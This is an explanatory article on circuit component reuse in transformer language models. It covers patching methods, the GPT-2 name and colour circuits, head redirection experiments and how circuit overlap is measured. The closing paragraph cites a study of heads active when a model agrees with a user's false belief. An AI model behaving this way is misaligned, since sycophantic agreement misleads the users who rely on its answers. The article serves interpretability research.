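# Reuse of the same circuit components across different tasks in transformers

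## What is a circuit, and what would it mean to reuse part of one?

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in nearly all current language models. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training sets the numbers inside the network without showing what they do, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out afterwards. They usually start from one narrow task, such as completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and search for the small part of the network that performs the task, which they call a circuit.

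Researchers have also published circuits for completing documentation in Python code, for picking an end year later than a start year, and for other tasks. Some components appear in more than one circuit. How common this is, and why it happens, affects whether circuit research can explain a model at all. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) describes the most pessimistic case, in which the model handles each task differently. Because a language model performs an indefinite number of tasks, a full catalogue of circuits would then be no easier to understand than the network itself. If circuits share components, work on one task yields predictions about others. However, editing a shared component to change one behaviour may disturb every other behaviour that depends on it, a risk that *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and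 Subramani, 2026) raises for model editing methods.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Most circuit research relies on a description of the transformer by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers study most). That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps separately for each position in the text. A layer consists of a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block. Each of these components reads the residual stream, computes something and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum:

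$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(head outputs)} + \sum \text{(MLP outputs)}$$

The model then normalises this vector and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. At every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and the better a key matches, the more weight its position gets. The values hold the content that the head will carry over. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula:

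$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, and the softmax makes the weights at each position sum to one. The output matrix then writes the weighted average of the values into the residual stream at the current position. In the sentence about John and Mary, a mover head at the last word has a query that matches the keys of names. The value at "Mary" carries the identity of that name, and the head's output raises the logit of "Mary". Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where the information comes from, are separable from the value and output matrices, which determine what the head moves. A head can therefore copy in the same way while attending to names in one text and colours in another.

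An MLP block processes each position separately. It passes the residual stream vector at that position through a layer of neurons, typically four times as wide as the vector, and adds the result back to the residual stream.

Any component can read what any earlier one wrote, so there is no fixed wiring between particular components. Two heads "connect" only to the extent that one writes in directions that the other reads. Every head also runs on every token of every text, so two tasks use the same head in a meaningful sense only if its output affects both answers, which takes an experiment to find out.

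### Switching parts off and swapping them

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses a pair of prompts that differ in one name. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the right answer "John". The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small on sentences of this type. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

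Ablation needs only the clean prompt. The researcher runs the model, replaces one component's output with zeros, and measures how far the logit difference falls. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the component's usual average output. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy for this reason, so they instead replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name the head was handling but keeps the information that it was handling a name.

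Activation patching uses both prompts. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of the method for non-experts, describes three runs. The model processes each prompt in a separate run, and in the third run it processes one of them with a single activation replaced by its value from the other. When Nanda patches the residual stream from the clean run into the corrupted run, the answer flips back to "Mary" if the patch is in the right place. Up to about layer 7, the right place is the second occurrence of the subject's name. After layer 8, it is the last word of the prompt, so the information that decides the answer must move between these positions around layers 7 and 8.

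The results of activation patching depend on the direction of the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that patching a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a late component needs the outputs of two earlier ones, A and B. Restoring only A has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If either output is enough on its own, restoring one restores the behaviour and corrupting one has no effect. Two researchers who patch in different directions can therefore identify different components as important for the same model and task.

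Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. In Nanda's pair, both sentences call for a name, so the components that establish that a name should come next stay invisible. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of corruption changes what a patch traces:

- With "Mary" as the giver in place of "John", both the identity of the right answer and its position in the first clause change, and patching picks up both.
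- With "Mary and John" in the first clause and "Mary" as the giver, the right answer is "John", still in second place. Patching now traces the identity of the name but not its position.
- With "Alice" as the giver, no name occurs twice, and patching brings in the components that respond to repetition as such.

A patched component may affect the output directly or through a later component, and path patching separates these two effects. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a head in layer 8 affects the answer through a mover head in layer 9. Merullo and colleagues describe a procedure with four runs. The first two store all activations for the two prompts. The third processes one prompt but takes the layer-8 head's output from the other. Later components keep their stored values, except the mover head, which recomputes its output from the altered residual stream. In the fourth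 run, the researcher inserts only this recomputed output and measures the logit difference. Any change must have come through the mover head. In practice, Merullo and colleagues also let the MLP blocks recompute, so a path through an MLP counts as part of the direct route between two heads.

All this is slow. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between components, and each patch costs a run of the model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with calculus. It takes the change in an activation between the two prompts and multiplies it by the gradient, the rate at which the measure $L$ responds to small changes in that activation:

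$$\Delta L \approx (z_{\text{corrupted}} - z_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Attribution patching requires two forward runs and one backward run. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation by a factor of about 30,000 when testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, and finds the approximation decent for the outputs of single heads but bad for the whole residual stream. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to connections. On two of three tasks, it recovered manually identified circuits better than an automated search with real patches did. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, its estimates matched real patching effects only loosely ($R^2$ = 0.27) and overstated them by a factor of about two. The method can apparently find roughly the right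 circuit even when its scores for individual connections are far off.

One known cause of error is a gradient that is near zero at the clean input even though a larger change would matter. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs (five in their experiments). Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), is now a common way to find circuits in larger models.

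### What counts as a circuit

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its components, the edges are the connections between them, and a circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Hanna and colleagues make this more exact. A task, in their definition, consists of pairs of clean and corrupted prompts together with a measure such as the logit difference. A circuit for that task is the smallest subgraph that is *faithful*: the model still behaves as before when every edge outside the subgraph carries its corrupted value. They score faithfulness as

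$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the measure with only the circuit intact, $b$ its value for the whole model on clean prompts and $b'$ its value on corrupted ones. A score of 1 means that the circuit accounts for everything the corruption destroys. Researchers settle for less in practice. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits that reach 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges, and the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for the sentence about John and Mary keep 87% of the model's logit difference.

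A model can have more than one faithful circuit for the same task. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A search may find only one of them. If searches on two tasks find different copies, the resulting circuits will share no components, even though the model uses both copies in both tasks. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports a similar case in practice. Searches on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common component that transferred from one family of relations to another. Low overlap between circuits is therefore weak evidence that a model uses separate components for two tasks.

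### Three strengths of reuse

The weakest form of reuse is that the same component matters in both tasks, and ablation is enough to establish it. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives a clear example in GPT-2 small. Of all the heads in layer 10, ablating head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2) did the most damage both on prompts that called for copying digits and on prompts that called for continuing a coded string at the end of a web address. This result doesn't show that the two tasks share a procedure.

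A stronger claim is that the component does the same job in both tasks. To support it, a researcher has to look at what the head attends to and what it writes. Wang and colleagues, for example, passed the vectors for many names through the value and output matrices of their mover heads and checked whether the same name was among the five highest logits. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If such a head also copies colours in a task about colours, it does the same job in both tasks. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that heads which serve several tasks often produce different outputs in each. When the researchers changed only the prompting style and not the task, 73% of one class of heads stayed the same on average, and so did their outputs.

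The strongest claim of reuse is that the same components interact in the same way across tasks. A head can attend in the same way in two tasks while other heads use its output differently. Induction heads usually raise the probability of the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for names, they attend as usual, but inhibition heads use their output to locate the repeated name. Evidence for a shared interaction therefore has to come from changing one component and predicting the effect on another. In a task about coloured objects, Merullo and colleagues made the inhibition heads attend to the wrong answers, and the mover heads then attended less to those answers, as the circuit for names predicts.

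Tasks can also share a procedure but few components. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) points out that a network can store a function such as squaring once for all programming languages, or separately for each, and make the same predictions either way. Storing it once takes fewer dimensions, which encourages training to find that solution but doesn't guarantee it. *Weight Patching* (2026) studied six instruction-following tasks and found that in all of them, heads gathered and routed information, while neurons stored it and carried out the task. But the neurons located for one task still worked best on that task.

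### Five explanations of an overlap

There are at least five possible explanations for why two circuits share components. They predict different results when a researcher rewords the prompt, moves to another task or removes a shared component.

| Explanation | New wording, same task | New task | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | Component stays and does the same job | It recurs in tasks that require the same computation | Those tasks fail in the same way; others survive |
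| Heuristic with a trigger in both tasks | Component drops out when the trigger goes, even if the right answer stays | It recurs wherever the trigger appears, useful or not | Accuracy falls where the trigger fits the answer and can rise where it misleads |
| Part that every task needs | Component stays | It stays, even in unrelated tasks | Nearly everything fails |
| Polysemantic component | Component stays, with a different job in each task | It recurs in tasks that have nothing in common | Both tasks suffer, in different ways |
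| Artefact of measurement | Overlap shifts with the prompt pair, measure or method | Any two tasks overlap about as much | At least one task hardly suffers |

The line between a mechanism and a heuristic is the hardest to draw, because both are triggered by particular conditions. They differ in how closely those conditions match the cases in which the output is right. Wang and colleagues tested this on their own circuit, which finds the right name by discarding the one that occurs twice. In prompts where Mary and John go to the store and John then gives a gift, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the gift, so that Mary's name also occurred twice. The answer is still "Mary", but the model now preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John did not hurt performance. The model therefore relies partly on repetition, which ordinary sentences can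 make misleading. It was still right in about three quarters of cases, so it also uses other cues. Merullo and colleagues give a similar explanation for a smaller overlap, in which three induction heads serve both the name task and a task about years, with prompts like "from the year 1732 to the year 17". They attribute the overlap to the heads matching a repeated pattern, which both prompts happen to contain.

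Some parts of a model are necessary for almost any task. Hanna and colleagues mention the connection from the input to the first MLP block, without which circuits are rarely faithful. Other parts are necessary for every task with a certain form of answer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) studies two tasks that both call for a yes or a no, and acknowledges that the heads they share might weigh evidence or might only prepare that answer. A third task with the same answers but a different problem would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

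Most attention heads are probably polysemantic. The work that examined head 10.2 found only 14 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that might have a single function, and estimated that about 90% have at least two. Li and Subramani give a reason to expect this, which is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Two tasks that rely on unrelated features can therefore easily use the same head or MLP block. Removing the whole component then damages both tasks, but removing only the neurons or directions that one task uses should leave the other intact. If the tasks shared a mechanism, that removal would damage both.

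Some of the overlap between circuits may be an artefact of the method used to find them. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that patching results depend noticeably on the measure and on how researchers corrupt the prompt. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and a second attribution method on the same tasks and models, and measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.23 between the two methods' circuits for the same task, but 0.56 between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. Ablating the shared components seriously damaged most tasks, which suggests that the overlap is real, but an overlap found with a single method still needs to be checked another way.

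Removing a component is the most direct check of whether a task uses it, but other components can partly compensate. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the mover heads they had found at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had contributed little began to copy the name instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, which would leave the effect of the removal visible but much reduced. If the model can still do a task after a component is removed, the overlap may be an artefact, or a backup may have replaced the component. Path patching from the component straight to the logits can help to distinguish these cases, because it holds the other heads at their stored values and so prevents backups from compensating.

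## Does the circuit for indirect objects reappear in another task?

Most research on component reuse goes back to a comparison between two tasks. Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 Small completes the sentence about John and Mary, and a year later Merullo and colleagues looked for the same circuit in a task about coloured objects. Researchers already knew that simple parts such as induction heads contribute to many tasks, but they had not shown this for a larger circuit. Both experiments used versions of GPT-2, which are now old and small. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the largest of its four versions has 1.5 billion parameters.

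### How GPT-2 Small finds the right name

In a typical prompt for the name task, the opening clause sends "John and Mary" to a store, and the text then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary". A model can find this answer by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. GPT-2 Small gives the right name an average probability of 49% on prompts like this. Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the circuit backwards from the logits, and sorted its 26 attention heads into seven classes.

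The model detects the repeated name at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads (mainly 0.1 and 3.0) attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Other heads detect the repetition in two steps. Previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11) copy information about each word to the word after it, so the position of "and" contains information about the "John" before it. At the second "John", induction heads (mainly 5.5 and 6.9) match this information and attend to "and". Later heads use the result to locate the first "John" and as a signal that the name has occurred before.

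Next, at the last word, "to", four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51 and read what the earlier heads wrote there. Their output changes the mover heads' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this path with activations from sentences about unrelated people, the mover heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The inhibition heads could be passing on which name to avoid, or which place in the sentence to avoid. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' output with their output on altered sentences. In one version, John and Mary swapped places in the opening clause, so the name to avoid stayed the same but its position changed. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, which means that the model now preferred "John". In another version, random names stood in the same places, and the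 logit difference fell only to 2.45. A simple sum fits all six combinations that they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 if the position signal is the original one and −1 if it points to the other name. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is defined the same way for the name's identity, and is 0 for a random name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. This is important for reuse because a position signal could work just as well for words that aren't names.

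Three mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) then attend from the word "to" to the earlier names. Because of the inhibition, most of their attention goes to "Mary" (0.59 on average). They raise the logit of the name they attend to. If these three heads are missing, eight backup heads do the same.

Two negative mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads make the model's prediction less confident, which would limit the penalty when it is wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general explanation. When earlier components predict a word that already occurs in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more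 likely. This behaviour accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on the output. In the name task, the mover heads predict "Mary", which also occurs earlier, so head 10.7 suppresses it by the same mechanism it uses on other text.

Wang and colleagues had already seen signs that other heads in the circuit were not specific to names. They ran the model on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to the previous occurrence of a token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the strongest induction pattern. Most of the mover and backup heads raised the logit of the correct next token, even though the sequences were not sentences about people.

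The circuit explains only part of how the model does the task, so any comparison with a second task will also be incomplete. The circuit contains no MLP blocks, yet the model fails when every MLP block after the first is removed. A search for weak points also found small groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, by as much as 3.09 logits.

### A question about colours

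Merullo and colleagues adapted their second task from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Each prompt describes three objects of different colours, followed by a question about the colour of one. In a typical prompt, "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter" are on a table, and the question is "What color is the pencil?" A solved example with three other objects comes first to show the model what kind of answer to give. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts from 17 objects and eight colours, along with a second version of each prompt in which the question is about a different object. Patching between the two versions shows which components determine the choice of colour, but not which ones make the model answer with a colour at all.

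GPT-2 Small performed poorly on this task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. It still named the right colour only 49.6% of the time. Its answer was always one of the three colours in the question, so random guessing among them would have scored 33%. On the name task, it ranked the right answer above the wrong one in every prompt.

The researchers first had to find the name circuit again in the larger model, GPT-2 Medium. The same kinds of heads reappeared, but while the negative mover heads in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the right name, head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John", the wrong name, which helps the model. This head had a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head.

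The colour circuit begins much like the name circuit. At the second "pencil", in the question, duplicate-token heads such as 6.4 and induction heads such as 9.3 attend to the first "pencil" or to the token after it. Many of these heads also detect the repeated name in the name task. The repeated name is the wrong answer in that task, but the repeated object in the colour task is the one whose colour is the right answer.

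The two circuits differ at the next step. Three content-gatherer heads (11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) attend from the last token of the prompt to the second "pencil" and to the word "color". They write information from these tokens into the residual stream, which changes the queries of the mover heads. They occupy the same place in the circuit as the inhibition heads, but direct the mover heads towards a token instead of away from one. The colour word comes just before the first "pencil", and Merullo and colleagues do not explain in detail how the mover heads get from the object to its colour. They describe the information from the content-gatherer heads only as a signal that helps the model find where to attend.

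Finally, mover heads attend to the three colours and copy the one that gets the most attention. Head 15.14 accounted for 28% of the logit difference and head 16.15 for another 13%. Both also copy names, although the relative importance of the mover heads changes between tasks. Head 18.5, for example, matters much more for names than for colours.

| Step in GPT-2 Medium | Name task | Colored Objects task |
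|---|---|---|
| Detect the repeated word | Duplicate-token and induction heads | Mostly the same heads |
| Direct the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 point away from the repeated name | Content-gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 point towards the object in the question |
| Copy the answer | Mover heads, including 15.14, 16.15, 17.4, 18.5 and 19.15 | Mostly the same heads |
| Lower a wrong answer | Negative mover head 19.1 | Head 19.1 has almost no effect |

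Merullo and colleagues compared the circuits by taking the top 2% of heads at each stage of path patching. The two circuits together contained 32 heads, of which 25 (78%) were in both. The other seven were the three inhibition heads, head 19.1 and the three content-gatherer heads. How much the 78% figure means depends on how one decides which heads belong to a circuit.

The researchers tested the content-gatherer heads by blocking their attention from the last token to the question. If these heads supply all the information about which object the question concerns, the model should then have to guess among the three colours. Accuracy fell to 35%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. When they blocked the same attention in three randomly chosen heads from these layers, accuracy stayed at 49.9% on average. In a more detailed test, blocking attention to the second "pencil" alone caused the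 drop, while blocking attention to "color" did not lower accuracy, perhaps because the solved example already makes clear that the answer is a colour.

### Redirecting the missing heads

The inhibition heads and head 19.1 are not part of the colour circuit, but they give the colours some attention. The inhibition heads attend to the answer of the solved example and to all three colours in the question, without favouring the two wrong ones. This slightly hurts performance, as the logit difference rose by 1–3% when Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of these heads with their output on the other version of the prompt. Head 19.1 gives the colours less than 5% of its attention. Most of the rest goes to the first token, a common sign that a head is idle.

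If the mover heads respond to inhibition in general, and not only to inhibition of names, then pointing the inhibition heads at the wrong colours should turn the mover heads away from those colours. To test this, Merullo and colleagues made each of the three inhibition heads, as well as head 19.1, split its attention from the last token of the prompt equally between the two wrong colours (black and yellow in the question about the pencil). The rest of the model ran as usual.

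| Heads redirected to the wrong colours | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four heads | 93.7% |

With all four heads redirected, the model corrected about seven in eight of its errors and made no new ones. However, the accuracy doesn't measure what GPT-2 Medium can do, because pointing the heads at the two wrong colours required knowing the right one. The gain from redirecting head 19.1 alone is also almost automatic. That head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the two wrong colours leaves the right one ahead more often. This gain shows that the head can do the same job for colours as for names, but it doesn't show how heads interact.

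The result for the inhibition heads is more informative, because these heads have little direct effect on the logits. Head 12.3 has some, but too little to explain the gain. Most of their influence must therefore pass through later components, which should be the mover heads if the model is reusing the name circuit. Merullo and colleagues checked this on the 496 prompts that the model had answered correctly from the start. After the intervention, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, while their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%. Their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Among the heads that the researchers had not redirected, those with the largest direct effect on the answer beforehand tended to gain the most (a rank correlation of 0.69).

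This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 25 heads in common, because the researchers changed one group of heads and saw another group change as expected from the name circuit. If the inhibition heads had encoded their signal in a form that works only for names, the mover heads would have continued to attend to the wrong colours and the prediction would have failed. A control that makes other heads in layers 12 and 13 attend to the wrong colours would strengthen the evidence, since any head that brings information about those colours to the last token might disturb the mover heads.

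But GPT-2 Medium does not activate the inhibition heads correctly by itself. The connection between the inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours, but the model does not normally use it to answer these questions. In both tasks, the unaltered model detects a repeated word and copies an answer, but it does something different between those two steps.

Merullo and colleagues suspect that the inhibition heads may run before the model has finished working out which object the question concerns, because the content-gatherer heads are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13. A deeper model could have more inhibition heads in later layers, and a model that passed its input through the same layers more than once could use these heads on the second pass. If this explanation is right, larger models should make fewer of these errors partly because their inhibition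 heads get the right signal, but the experiment does not test this prediction.

Some errors also come from head 19.15, a mover head that copies answers in both tasks but attends too strongly to the word "brown" and, to a lesser extent, "orange". When a brown object is among the three choices, the head often promotes "brown" whether or not it is the right answer. It does this even when "brown" occurs only in the solved example, which the other mover heads almost never attend to.

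### Inhibition in longer lists

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examines what the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small transmit and whether the model uses them outside the name task. The researchers split the matrices of each head into 64 simpler parts, each of which writes along a single direction in the residual stream. In most of the inhibition heads, one or two of these parts carried much of the signal to mover head 9.9. The researchers then replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a vector along that direction. The mover head avoided either the first or the second name in the sentence, depending on which way the vector pointed. Random heads did not have this effect.

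The vector came from the model's weights, not the prompt, so it contained no information about any particular name. The inhibition signal can therefore indicate the first or second position without identifying what is there, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that position matters more than identity. Swapping this signal between pairs of nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference but changed the model's preferred name in only 35% of cases, so the signal is probably not the only thing that controls the choice.

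The next test was a shopping task called Laundry List. Each prompt lists several objects to buy, then mentions all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the remaining one. Without any intervention, the inhibition heads were highly active on these prompts and attended to the objects that occurred twice. They are also active in ordinary web text, mostly in lists. For example, when the model is about to continue "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already in the list.

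This result partly addresses what the colour experiment left open, because the model activates the heads on its own and on words that are not names. But the shopping task has the same structure as the name task. In both, the right answer is the only candidate that appears once in the prompt, and with two objects the tasks would be nearly identical. The result shows that the mechanism extends to new words and longer lists, but it gives less evidence about whether the mechanism serves a different kind of problem.

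A single direction was enough to choose between two names, but with more objects it could only move the mover head's attention to the first or the last. Three directions together could select any object in a short list, but at around nine or ten objects the regions that corresponded to each object became small and fragmented. When the researchers set the signal to match the position of the right answer, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it reached about 51%, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four. As in the colour experiment, they had to know the answer to do this. These results suggest that GPT-2 Small can represent positions in a list better than it can choose the right one.

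### Less similar tasks and larger models

Merullo and colleagues chose the name and colour tasks for their similarity. They had studied the colour task for earlier work and noticed that, like the name task, it requires selecting an answer from a list of candidates. The 78% overlap therefore gives little indication of how much overlap is typical. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* takes the similarly cautious view that this work proves reuse can occur but gives no reason to presume either reuse or its absence in a new setting. Whether the model still uses the circuit when the name task's prompt is reworded is a separate question.

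For comparison, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two other tasks in GPT-2 Medium. One was Greater-Than, the task about start and end years. Of the 18 components in its circuit, three induction heads (17%) were also in the name circuit. The colour circuit shared those three heads and a mover head, 14.14 (22%). MLP blocks do most of the number comparison in Greater-Than, but the name and colour circuits contain no MLP blocks. The low overlap is evidence that path patching does not simply return the same prominent heads for every task.

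The other comparison task was World Capitals, with prompts such as "The capital of France is". The answer is not in the prompt, so the model must retrieve it from its weights. Early MLP blocks add information at the position of the country, and later heads attend to that position and raise the logit of the capital. Four of the seven heads in this last step were also mover heads in both earlier circuits, including head 19.15. But the earlier steps were so different that only four of the circuit's 16 components (25%) were shared. The mover heads also have a slightly different effect here, since they attend to "France" but raise the logit of "Paris". They seem to pass on whatever the MLP blocks have stored at that position, which may be the word itself or a fact about it.

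The reuse of individual heads was less clear in larger models. Merullo and colleagues ran only the first stage of path patching on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, and listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. In GPT-2 Large, the two lists shared five heads, all of them mover heads. In GPT-2 XL, the lists had no heads in common, but four of the ten heads from the name task still acted as mover heads on prompts about colours, and one acted as a negative mover head.

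Merullo and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models having more ways to reach the same result. Comparing only the top ten heads may also contribute. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 XL has 1,200, so ten heads are a much smaller share of the larger model. If copying is spread over dozens of heads, two tasks can share many of them and still have different heads in the top ten. Testing this would require a full comparison of the circuits in GPT-2 XL, which their preliminary analysis did not include.

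Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, provide further evidence that a role can persist even when different heads fill it. They studied the name task in Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many points during training. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found the same main steps as in GPT-2 Small, with inhibition heads directing mover heads. However, the smallest of these models had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, and heads that suppress copying lowered the wrong name's score, as head 19.1 does in GPT-2 Medium.

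Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 began to act as a mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads compensated for such losses, and the measured importance of each step in the circuit stayed roughly constant. Tigges and colleagues compared one task across models and stages of training, so their results do not show whether two tasks in the same model share heads. The results make the GPT-2 XL finding less surprising, since a model evidently has several heads that can fill the same role. If GPT-2 XL uses different mover heads for names and colours, the name circuit still helps researchers predict how the model handles colours, but editing a head for one task might leave the other unchanged.

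## How is the overlap between two circuits measured, and when does the figure mislead?

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. For two circuits with component sets $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap between two circuits can be measured with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components they share by the number found in either circuit. The index is 1 when the circuits are identical and 0 when they share nothing. Merullo and colleagues report an overlap of 78% for the name and colour tasks. The two circuits share 25 heads, while four heads are found only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the index is 25/(25 + 4 + 3) = 25/32.

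Dividing the number of shared components by the size of one circuit gives a higher figure than the Jaccard index. The 25 shared heads are 86% of the 29 heads in the name circuit and 89% of the 28 in the colour circuit. The difference from the Jaccard index is small here, but it can be larger when circuits share less. If two circuits of equal size share two thirds of their components, their Jaccard index is only 0.5.

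The 22% overlap between the colour task and Greater-Than, the task about start and end years, is the four shared heads divided by the 18 components of the Greater-Than circuit alone. The 78% overlap between the name and colour tasks uses a different denominator. Dividing by the size of just one circuit would make it 86% or 89%, depending on which circuit is used. As a Jaccard index, the Greater-Than overlap is 4/(18 + 28 − 4) = 4/42, or about 10%. The World Capitals figure needs the same correction.

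| Circuit compared with the colour circuit (28 heads) | Shared | Share of this circuit | Jaccard index | Jaccard index, heads only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name task (29 heads) | 25 | 86% | 78% | 78% |
| Greater-Than (9 heads, 9 MLP blocks) | 4 | 22% | 10% | 12% |
| World Capitals (7 heads, 9 MLP blocks) | 4 | 25% | 10% | 13% |

Even the recalculated figures are only roughly comparable, because Merullo and colleagues considered only attention heads for the name and colour circuits, but both heads and MLP blocks for Greater-Than. Half of the Greater-Than circuit therefore could not have appeared in the other two. Even if all nine of the Greater-Than heads had also been in the colour circuit, the Jaccard index between those two circuits could not have exceeded 24%. Counting only heads removes this limit. The difference between 78% and 12% is still large, so the conclusion that the name and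 colour circuits are unusually similar still holds.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose someone picks 29 of GPT-2 Medium's 384 heads at random, and someone else picks 28. On average, the two sets will share 29 × 28/384 heads, or about two, which gives a Jaccard index of about 4%. Hanna and colleagues test overlaps against this kind of baseline with the hypergeometric distribution. If a model has $N$ components and the circuits have $K$ and $n$, the probability that random circuits share exactly $k$ is

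$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The name and colour circuits share 25 heads, far beyond the seven that would already occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But many overlaps this unlikely to occur by chance reveal little about a shared mechanism. Two unrelated tasks can easily pass this test because real circuits are not random sets of heads.

Two circuits may share heads partly because both have many heads in the same layers. Mover heads, for example, are concentrated in the last third of GPT-2 Medium. If two circuits each contain four of the 16 heads in a layer, they will share one head there on average by chance. A fairer baseline shuffles heads only within their layers, so that each random circuit has as many heads in every layer as the real one.

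The figure can also mislead because some heads matter for almost any text. Shuffling cannot correct for this, so the baseline has to come from other tasks. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared the heads involved when a model agrees with a user's false belief with those involved when it evaluates a false statement. Pandey ranked heads by how much their output changed between true and false versions of a prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the top 15 for each task had 13 in common, compared with about one expected by chance. Replacing one of the tasks with a version that did not involve correctness reduced the overlap to five. Unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic still overlapped four to seven times as much as expected by chance.

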